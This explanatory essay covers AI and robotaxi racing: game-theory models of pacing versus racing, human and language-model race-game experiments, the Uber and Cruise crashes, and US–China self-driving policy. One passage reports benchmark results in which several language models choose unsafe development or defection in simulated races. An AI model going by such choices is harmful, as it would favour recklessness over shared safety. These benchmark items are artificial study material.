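AI firms often finish a system long before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh model this lag by assuming that each firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time before it becomes visible, profitable and dangerous. A firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but with both firms at top speed it never closes the gap, so the cheater earns higher profits until disaster strikes.

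The last column of the table gives the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained, measured in the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. This lag grows about sevenfold when the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Rivals who are more afraid of disaster can therefore tolerate longer delays in seeing each other's work, while those who are only a little better off pacing need to see it almost immediately.

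Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest placing independent evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems.

### Who stops first?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and study why such an agreement is difficult.

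In this model, each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Only advancing the technology creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. They keep earning from what they have already built. If a disaster is likely enough, each firm wants to stop provided that the other does too. When each firm knows that its rival is rational and can see it stop, both stop in time.

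Slow news makes it risky to stop first. The firm stands still while its rival, unaware that it has stopped, moves ahead and keeps the danger alive. In the simplest version, with discount rate *r* and hazard λ, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if news takes longer on average than

(λ − α + β)/(*r*α)

With *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this is 15 units of time. A disaster is certain in that equilibrium, but the firms may coordinate on stopping instead.

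Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. Making progress easier to see can then do harm before it does good. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can agree to stop together on a set date. Neither wants to wait for proof that the other has stopped, because waiting that long is too dangerous. When news arrives faster, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, and the agreement collapses. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster. Restraint becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. A firm can then risk stopping first, knowing that a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

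In this example, 8% can be enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. With an average delay of 2, the firms can stop only if each puts the chance that the other is rational at about 9% or more. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.6 with everything else the same raises that threshold to about 38%. Even with instant news, the firms still need some trust, because a firm that is nearly certain its rival will never stop has no reason to stop either.

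### From AI firms to cars and weapons

Both models assume a disaster that ruins everyone, but most car crashes don't do that. Robotaxi companies are therefore probably in the low-hazard region, where pacing cannot last without outside pressure. A regulator could make companies share the danger by suspending all of them after one has a serious crash, but that would punish careful companies for a rival's mistakes.

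Armies differ from companies because they care mainly about relative strength. In the pacing model, this makes β almost as large as α, so equal progress benefits neither side much. With α = 2 and *g* = 0.5, pacing together becomes the better choice at a hazard of 0.5 when β is 1, but at only 0.05 when β is 1.9. In both cases, racing stops being an equilibrium at a hazard of 1. Two armies would therefore be better off pacing together even if the shared hazard were small, but they could remain stuck in a race over a much wider range of hazards than companies could. The leader would also have to let its adversary catch up, which a government is unlikely to accept if it fears an attack.

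Neither model includes the central choice in the one-shot models, which was whether to cut safety work to save time. In the pacing model, safety knowledge grows at the same speed whatever the firms do. Firms misbehave by moving too fast, and a rival can often see that, because a new robotaxi service runs on public streets and an army eventually shows or uses a new drone. Skipped trials are much harder to see. Rivals who watch each other are therefore probably less able to enforce careful testing than the models suggest, even if they can enforce a limit on deployment.

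Weapons may also stay dangerous after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider this case and find that a firm's decision to stop depends on how quickly the danger is growing, not on how great it already is. A severe but steady danger gives the firm no reason to stop, because it will face that danger anyway. By the same reasoning, an army that already faces a high risk of accidental war may see little extra harm in fielding another autonomous system.

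A government that halts a weapons programme can usually restart it, whereas *Racing to Ruin* treats stopping as permanent. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could help rivals stop earlier, but could also prolong a dangerous race.

### How people play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to play an online race in pairs of strangers. Each player acted as a company and chose in each round between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Players could see what their rival had done in earlier rounds. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

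The points from each round also favoured unsafe play:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

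Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round onwards both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. The 10% group, which they added later, chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

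The rules help explain why a large increase in the maximum risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, while facing only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player averages about 109 points when the maximum is 10% and about 99 when it is 90%. If both players are unsafe throughout, they average 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So in the two riskier groups, each player had a strong reason to be slightly less safe than the other, but both lost heavily if they kept doing this.

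The more interesting findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later. The link between rivals' choices looks like tit for tat, but it does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. A player who is often unsafe may provoke unsafe replies, which then make that player's next unsafe choice look like a response to the rival.

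The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the odds of a player choosing unsafe play were about a quarter lower for each extra step that player was ahead. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just been unsafe while their rival was safe, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction, with more unsafe play from those further ahead.

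The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a rival they can see than of whether fear of a shared disaster would make them hold back.

Language models differ widely from one another in the same game. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time over the first five rounds, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, with GPT-5.4-nano the main exception, whereas people used a wide range. When tested on the game, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, so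 its choices may be weak evidence of strategy. Models also differ in one-shot games such as the prisoner's dilemmas of *GT-HarmBench*, which include the drone negotiation. In those, Grok 4.1 Fast chose the cooperative action 2% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. An army that asked a language model whether to hold back could get opposite advice depending on the supplier.

### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

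Most of the agreements so far depend on rivals watching each other. Roussel and colleagues argue that two states might stop racing towards superintelligence even without monitoring each other, because each fears the result. They are answering critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. That warning would not be decisive if China also had reason to stop.

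Their model gives a safe victory a value of 1 and a disaster a value of −*C*. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. Because the pausing state moves more slowly, it is less likely to win against one that races. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

| Conditions | Both can settle on a pause if *C* is at least | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is at least |
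|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, luck matters little | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, luck matters little | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a joint pause is stable once a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will still race if it expects the other to, so the two need some way to reassure each other, which brings back the problem of detection. Fear alone produces a moratorium only when the ratio is above 8.9.

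When one state is ahead, the two pause at different values of *C*. Suppose the lead is 0.2 on the scale where racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* reaches about 1.4, but the rival joins the pause only when *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's pause gives its rival a chance to overtake it, as the critics warn.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They point to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, to new government safety institutes, and to polls showing public concern. These are signs of worry, but they don't measure how much power a government would give up to avoid a disaster. When both states "pause" in the model, one still wins, but does so safely, so a pause is closer to careful development than to a ban.

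For this reason, the model may be a better fit for an agreement to finish testing weapons before fielding them than for an agreement never to build them. But for most autonomous weapons, *C* falls short of the thresholds. A drone that destroys the wrong truck, or even kills its own side's soldiers, does far less damage than losing a war, so *C* is well below 1 and both armies race. Self-interest is more likely to restrain them when a system could start a nuclear war by mistake, because *C* could then exceed any of these thresholds.

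## Has competition made self-driving car companies less careful?

Uber cut the number of operators in its test cars from two to one, and Cruise ran cars with nobody at the wheel, so both removed people who might have prevented a serious accident. An Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and a Cruise car dragged one along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Both cases look like a race to the bottom on safety, in which each rival lowers its precautions because the others may lower theirs. Showing that competition was the cause requires separate evidence, since a company can also hurry because of bonuses or an impatient boss.

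### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph in Tempe at about ten at night, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

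| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown, motionless object | Kept going |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Kept going |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Kept going |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back its brakes for one second |
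| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to watch for this.

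Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, well below what the car could do, to prevent violent manoeuvres over false alarms. If avoiding a collision needed harder braking, the software waited a second to check that the danger was real and to let the operator take over, but without warning them. If a collision was unavoidable by then, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. If braking had reached this limit immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph instead of 39.

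The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber took the time to fix the conflict after the crash. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

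All this left the operator as the main defence. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for doing little about the well-known problem that people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails.

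Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, and told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars. The second person had also helped watch the road and reminded the first to pay attention. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

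The NTSB attributed these failures to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The board also blamed Arizona, which did not review developers' safety plans before letting them test. The board did not mention competition in its statement of causes.

### Why Uber was in a hurry

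The best evidence about Uber's motives came out in court, six weeks before the crash. Waymo had sued Uber for allegedly stealing trade secrets through Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving project in January 2016 and founded Otto, a company Uber soon bought. Quartz published some of the messages Waymo's lawyers showed the jury. In February 2016 Levandowski texted Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, "I just see this as a race and we need to win", and added that they should find all the shortcuts they could. That April, a colleague taking notes on Kalanick's priorities wrote that "going slower is NOT an option anymore" and that catching up was the only reality that mattered.

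Kalanick testified that he had thought Uber was lagging and had planned to hire a star engineer from its rival, according to Reuters' *Kalanick takes the stand in Waymo trial* (2018). Levine and Somerville reported that he saw self-driving cars as a matter of Uber's survival. He had reason to, because by 2014 he was hearing that Google, which had invested in Uber in 2013, planned its own ride-hailing service. CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle* describes internal Google documents with a plan to "consume" all of Uber's profits by 2025. In the race models' terms, Uber's enmity was high because a rival with no drivers to pay could have undercut its entire business.

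This is strong evidence that Uber felt it was in a race, but much weaker evidence about safety. The trial concerned trade secrets, and a "shortcut" could equally have meant buying Otto or skipping a test. The companies settled before a verdict. Levandowski and Kalanick had lost their jobs by the summer of 2017, before Uber removed the second operator.

Levandowski was already impatient with caution at Google, the company everyone else was chasing, before he joined Uber's effort to catch up. The Verge quotes a message he sent to Google's co-founder Larry Page, complaining that the team was too slow because of "risk aversion" and a lack of urgency. He later told *The New Yorker*, as quoted by KQED, that for someone whose job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern". At Otto's offices, someone handed out orange stickers reading "Safety third", according to a Bloomberg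 article quoted by Gruber (2017).

Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees of the self-driving unit and saw internal documents, gives the fullest account of the months just before the crash. The employees described pressure to catch up with competitors, but also a more immediate worry that Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, might cancel the project. Its leaders therefore planned to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride in about April 2018. In November 2017 the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said this was for safety, since sudden manoeuvres could startle other drivers, but some employees suspected that the smoother ride was also a reason.

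Some Uber employees also had a financial reason to hurry, because they received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber later admitted that its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Managers cared about how many miles the cars drove without help, which gave operators a reason not to intervene. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* points out that two operators could log twice as many miles in separate cars as they could together.

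Uber had plenty of warning before the crash. Some employees objected to having a single operator in each car. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) lists public signs of trouble going back to December 2016, when an Uber car ran a red light in San Francisco and the company wrongly blamed the person inside. According to Fortune (2018), a manager told executives five days before Herzberg's death that several backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. Uber was still planning to launch a service in Arizona by the end of the year.

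Rivalry and office politics are hard to separate here. Managers feared their boss more directly than they feared Waymo, but he had reason to consider cancelling the unit because it was so far behind. Competition may therefore have put pressure on the engineers through a demonstration date and a bonus target, even if nobody mentioned a rival.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had permission from California to carry paying passengers without a safety driver. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which ran her over. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the crash from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned. Koopman found that the car could have avoided the woman if it had braked as soon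 as she entered its lane. It stopped after the impact, but its software wrongly registered a side collision. About a twentieth of a second later the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and it dragged her 20 feet. The software had still not detected her when a slipping wheel caused the car to stop again.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car when it was already moving. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons. Its cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews, which should have been a warning. Koopman also suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly after a collision. These are Koopman's inferences rather than admissions by Cruise's managers.

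A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise published, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. It also found that Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video in meetings with officials that day without mentioning the dragging, and that in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw a video that ended at the impact. The company's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

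Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators at Cruise, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead regulators. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Smith (2024) adds that Quinn Emanuel also represented GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. This omission is important because any commercial pressure could have come from GM, which owned Cruise.

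In a later deal with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million, according to KSFO, and Transport Topics reports a further $112,500 fine from California's utilities commission. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market.

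### How much of this was rivalry?

For each decision that made the two crashes more likely or more harmful, the evidence that the company was rushing is stronger than the evidence that a rival caused the rush.

| Decision | Reasons | Link to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Uber removes the second operator | More test cars, simpler note-taking | Indirect, through pressure to catch up |
| Uber limits emergency braking | False alarms, perhaps a smoother ride for the chief executive | Indirect, through fear that he would cancel a lagging project |
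| Uber switches off Volvo's braking | Radar interference | None shown |
| Cruise removes safety drivers | Business and publicity, in Koopman's judgement | Plausible but undocumented |
| Cruise designs cars to pull over after a collision | Clearing the road, perhaps after complaints about blocked traffic | None shown |

Uber resembles the reckless laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues. Cruise was much closer to the leader, so it fits the older prediction that a narrow gap is dangerous. But if a company far behind and one nearly level both count as confirmation, these cases are a weak test of the theory. Waymo competed in San Francisco under the same regulators and kept its permits, so rivalry alone cannot explain what happened to Cruise.

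The messages in the Waymo case show the ambition to win but do not connect it to any precaution. A memo in which a manager gave up a specific precaution because of a rival's launch date would be much better evidence.

### What the Waymo and Tesla records can show

Waymo had by far the longest driverless record in the United States by late 2026, and its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and calculated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

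Such a comparison depends on how much the cars drive and in what conditions. A robotaxi that stays on mapped city streets should be compared with people driving on similar streets, because a national average also includes country roads and ice. Waymo chose the comparison and did the calculation, so outsiders have reason to check it. The data on human drivers are also incomplete, because people don't report every crash to the police. This is less of a problem for injuries than for minor damage, and a fair amount of error would not erase a difference as large as 82%.

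Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers kill roughly one person for every 80 million miles they travel, or about three over 270 million miles, so one crash more or less would change the result considerably.

Waymo's average may also hide problems in particular places. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The number of recalls is a poor measure of carelessness, because a recall shows that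 a company has acknowledged a fault as well as that the fault exists.

Tesla is much harder to assess. It began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Crashes from that period don't show how safe the cars would have been without the employee, who may have prevented others. Tesla also had NHTSA withhold the descriptions of its early Austin crashes from the agency's public data as confidential business information, while Waymo's descriptions were public.

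The missing descriptions matter because a crash count alone is hard to interpret. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. The NTSB found that another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of them, usually from behind. Someone who saw only the total might have thought the cars drove terribly, while someone who also read the descriptions might have thought they were almost blameless, a few months before one of them killed Herzberg.

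Counting how often a human has to take over is no more reliable. Uber's operators had to take over unusually often, which was a bad sign in that case. But the NTSB warns that a cautious developer may record more takeovers because its system hands over control early. A company that wants a lower count can let its cars drive for longer before they hand over control.

To tell whether competition has made Waymo or Tesla less careful, researchers would need to see how each company's testing changed when a rival started to catch up, and companies rarely publish that. Even perfect safety data would not settle the question, because Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers and still be less safe than they would have been without a rival.

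### When does care pay?

What happened to Uber and Cruise suggests, more optimistically, that the market and the authorities punish carelessness. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber eventually went back to two operators and hired experienced safety managers, but it restarted testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and later offered Waymo's cars through its own app, as Everything-PR recounts. Cruise closed four years after that sale. Waymo, whose engineers Levandowski had found too timid, came to lead the market.

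Losing a permit seems to have mattered more than being fined. The three penalties against Cruise totaled about $2.1 million, whereas Uber's self-driving unit was spending about $600 million a year, according to Business Insider. A company that loses its permit can't earn fares or gather data while its rivals carry on. Lawsuits can add to the cost, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. But federal law bars anyone from using an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages.

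Permits protect the public only where authorities require them and use them to oversee testing. When California ordered Uber to stop testing without a permit in December 2016, the company could continue in Arizona, which required much less. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

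Crashes are also too rare to expose most careless companies quickly. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, before it killed anyone there. A company whose cars killed someone every 10 million miles on average, about eight times the rate for American drivers, would still have a 61% chance of completing 5 million miles without a death. Its managers, investors and regulators could take the clean record as proof that the missing precautions had been unnecessary, and a more careful rival would have no better record to justify its extra spending.

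Secrecy further weakens the incentive to be careful. Koopman argues that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was the main reason it had to shut down its service. That gives other companies a strong reason not to hide things from regulators, but it also suggests that Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been open about the crash, even though its cars could drag a person without detecting her. The punishment also depended partly on luck, because another agency happened to tell the state about the dragging.

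One company's crash can also hurt its careful rivals, which reduces the reward for being careful. Koopman warns that a badly handled crash could threaten the whole industry, but so far the damage has fallen mostly on the company responsible. Waymo and GM kept testing on public roads after Herzberg's death, according to Business Insider, and Waymo kept operating in San Francisco after Cruise lost its permits. Robotaxi companies have therefore suffered less from each other's crashes than Polborn's model of a common catastrophe assumes, and a careful company has been able to gain from a rival's failure.

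Waymo's success is still weaker evidence that caution helps a company succeed than it looks. Google started the project six years before Uber set up its self-driving unit, and had the money to wait for revenue. Caution may have helped Waymo take the lead, but being ahead and well funded also made it easier to be cautious. If a shrinking lead makes a leader less careful, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, Waymo's caution won't be fully tested until a rival gets close.

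## How did self-driving cars become a contest between the United States and China?

Waymo and Tesla, which compete for the same passengers, both warned the Senate Commerce Committee about Chinese competition on 4 February 2026. In *Written Testimony* (2026), Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, described a "global race with Chinese AV companies" for an industry worth a trillion dollars. Speaking for Tesla, Moravy predicted in *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026) that China would shape the technology, its standards and the world market if the United States did not lead. Both companies used this commercial competition to argue that Congress should change safety rules through a national law on self-driving cars.

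### The case for hurrying

Senators of both parties made the same argument. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, announced the hearing in the committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026) as part of "the race with China". In his opening statement, published in the committee's *Chairman Cruz*, he warned that Congress would push innovation elsewhere if it failed to act. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, wanted American standards to lead the world instead of Chinese ones, according to wallstreet-online's *Tesla und Waymo warnen*. But the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* describes members of both parties asking for reassurance about jobs, among other things.

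The industry's advocates disagreed on who was ahead. Peña said that Waymo had the largest fleet in the world, followed by Chinese companies. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) spoke for an industry association that includes Waymo and called the United States the current leader. But Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put Chinese companies ahead in driverless miles, deployments and fleet size. The advocates may have been counting different things. Both a narrow lead and a deficit served as reasons to hurry, much as a nonexistent missile gap had in the late 1950s.

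The companies asked for some new rules as well as fewer existing ones. Peña wanted Congress to drop requirements for manual controls in driverless vehicles, create a national crash database, and make every manufacturer write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo already writes one and has paid an outside firm to audit its method, so the requirement would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer.

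### Four bills

The China argument had not produced a national safety law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Set national safety rules for autonomous vehicles and limit what states can require | A House subcommittee approved it 12–11 in February |
| Stay in Your Lane Act | Keep each system within conditions that its maker has defined as safe | Two Democrats introduced it in the Senate |
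| BUILD America 250 Act | Fund highways and create a safety framework for driverless trucks | A House committee approved it 62–2 in May |
| Connected Vehicle Security Act | Ban Chinese vehicles and connected-car technology | Sponsors from both chambers struck a deal, and House leaders planned a vote |

The SELF DRIVE Act relies on self-certification, which means the manufacturer, not a regulator, declares that its product meets the standard. American carmakers already certify ordinary cars this way. It works reasonably well for brakes because NHTSA can buy a car, measure its stopping distance and compare the result with a number in the standard, but a safety case has no such number. Reason objects that the bill uses subjective words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately", and that a company could submit its safety case and start operating, without prior outside review, unless NHTSA objected.

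Companion legislation would let each manufacturer put up to 90,000 vehicles a year on the road that are exempt from federal standards written for human drivers, up from 2,500. The cap matters most to companies such as Zoox, whose vehicles have no manual controls, because a robotaxi built from an ordinary car needs no exemption. The current cap allows a company to serve a few cities, while the new one would allow it to build a national fleet before regulators had much evidence about the design.

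The Stay in Your Lane Act, by Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would instead require manufacturers to define where and when their systems, including driver assistance, can drive safely, and would forbid the systems to operate outside those conditions. The bill would constrain Tesla much more than Waymo, because Waymo already confines its cars to mapped areas, whereas Tesla owners can use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on any road. Reason found no evidence that the sponsors had designed the bill to help Waymo.

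Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, and Bob Latta, a Republican, released the first draft of the SELF DRIVE Act together (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A month later Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill, although she still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Other Democrats complained that the bill had moved away from the draft they had helped to write. Latta told Fox News that the bill would let the United States set the global standard "as we compete with China", but this did not regain their support.

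Supporters then hoped to attach the bill to the highway package, which contained a stricter framework for trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) explain in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that truck makers would have to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The package never reached the House floor. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* reported that Congress was likely to extend the old highway law into 2027 instead. Unpassed bills lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers, so sponsors of either self-driving bill would have to start again.

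### Looser rules without a new law

Regulators acted without waiting for Congress. In April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework for automated vehicles, saying "we're in a race with China to out-innovate" (quoted in Hayek, 2026, *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*). In the first half of 2026, NHTSA proposed exempting vehicles without manual controls from several old requirements, such as windscreen wipers and a visible gear display. It also proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal, which would help Tesla launch its Cybercab.

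These changes give up little safety in themselves. Nobody needs to see through the windscreen of a driverless car, and a car without a brake pedal would still have to stop within the same distance. But Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) points out that the braking standard does not cover whether a car brakes at the right moment. In Tempe, the software in Uber's car held back the brakes even though they worked.

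NHTSA intends to fill this gap with tests of driving behaviour. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, aimed to finish the new standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was still preparing an early notice to ask for comments on them. It had already granted the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA was therefore removing old rules faster than it was introducing new ones, and a robotaxi company could expand for years before it had to pass a federal driving test.

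It is doubtful that rivalry with China caused the changes to the rules for autonomous vehicles. The administration was cutting rules of every kind, under an order requiring agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation. In the same months, NHTSA postponed a requirement for seat belt reminders, and the federal truck regulator stopped requiring drivers to carry a paper manual for their electronic logbooks. Officials might well have made the same changes for autonomous vehicles without a Chinese rival in mind. NHTSA also kept investigating crashes, and in May 2026 opened an inquiry into the robotaxi company Avride.

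### Texas and California

American states also compete with each other. A governor who wants jobs and investment can attract companies with lighter rules, and neighbouring states may then relax their own rules to keep up. Uber, for example, moved its tests to Arizona, where the rules were lighter, after California stopped them in 2016.

California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles for each stage, from testing with a safety driver to full deployment, and a second agency decides whether a company may charge passengers. For years, Texas required little more than insurance, registration, a data recorder and compliance with traffic laws. At the hearing, Cruz praised Texas, his home state, for getting into "the fast lane".

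Companies do not always choose the state with the lightest rules. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, observes that some companies chose California for its certainty and others Texas for its flexibility, while Waymo went to both. A permit that is hard to get can reassure passengers and investors, and California has a large market of its own. Texas has also moved a little closer to California's approach. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run commercial vehicles without a driver, although the state relies largely on the companies' own statements that they meet the conditions. The two states seem to offer companies different advantages more than they compete to have the weakest rules, but a small state with less to offer might feel more pressure to be lenient.

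A federal law that overrode state rules would end this competition. Its effect on road safety would depend on the federal rules, because a weak national standard would replace California's requirements with looser ones. Smith warns of years of litigation over what states could still do, and stresses that states are the ones that can order an unsafe vehicle off the road. Arizona's suspension of Uber and California's suspension of Cruise support this point.

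### What China did after the Xiaomi crash

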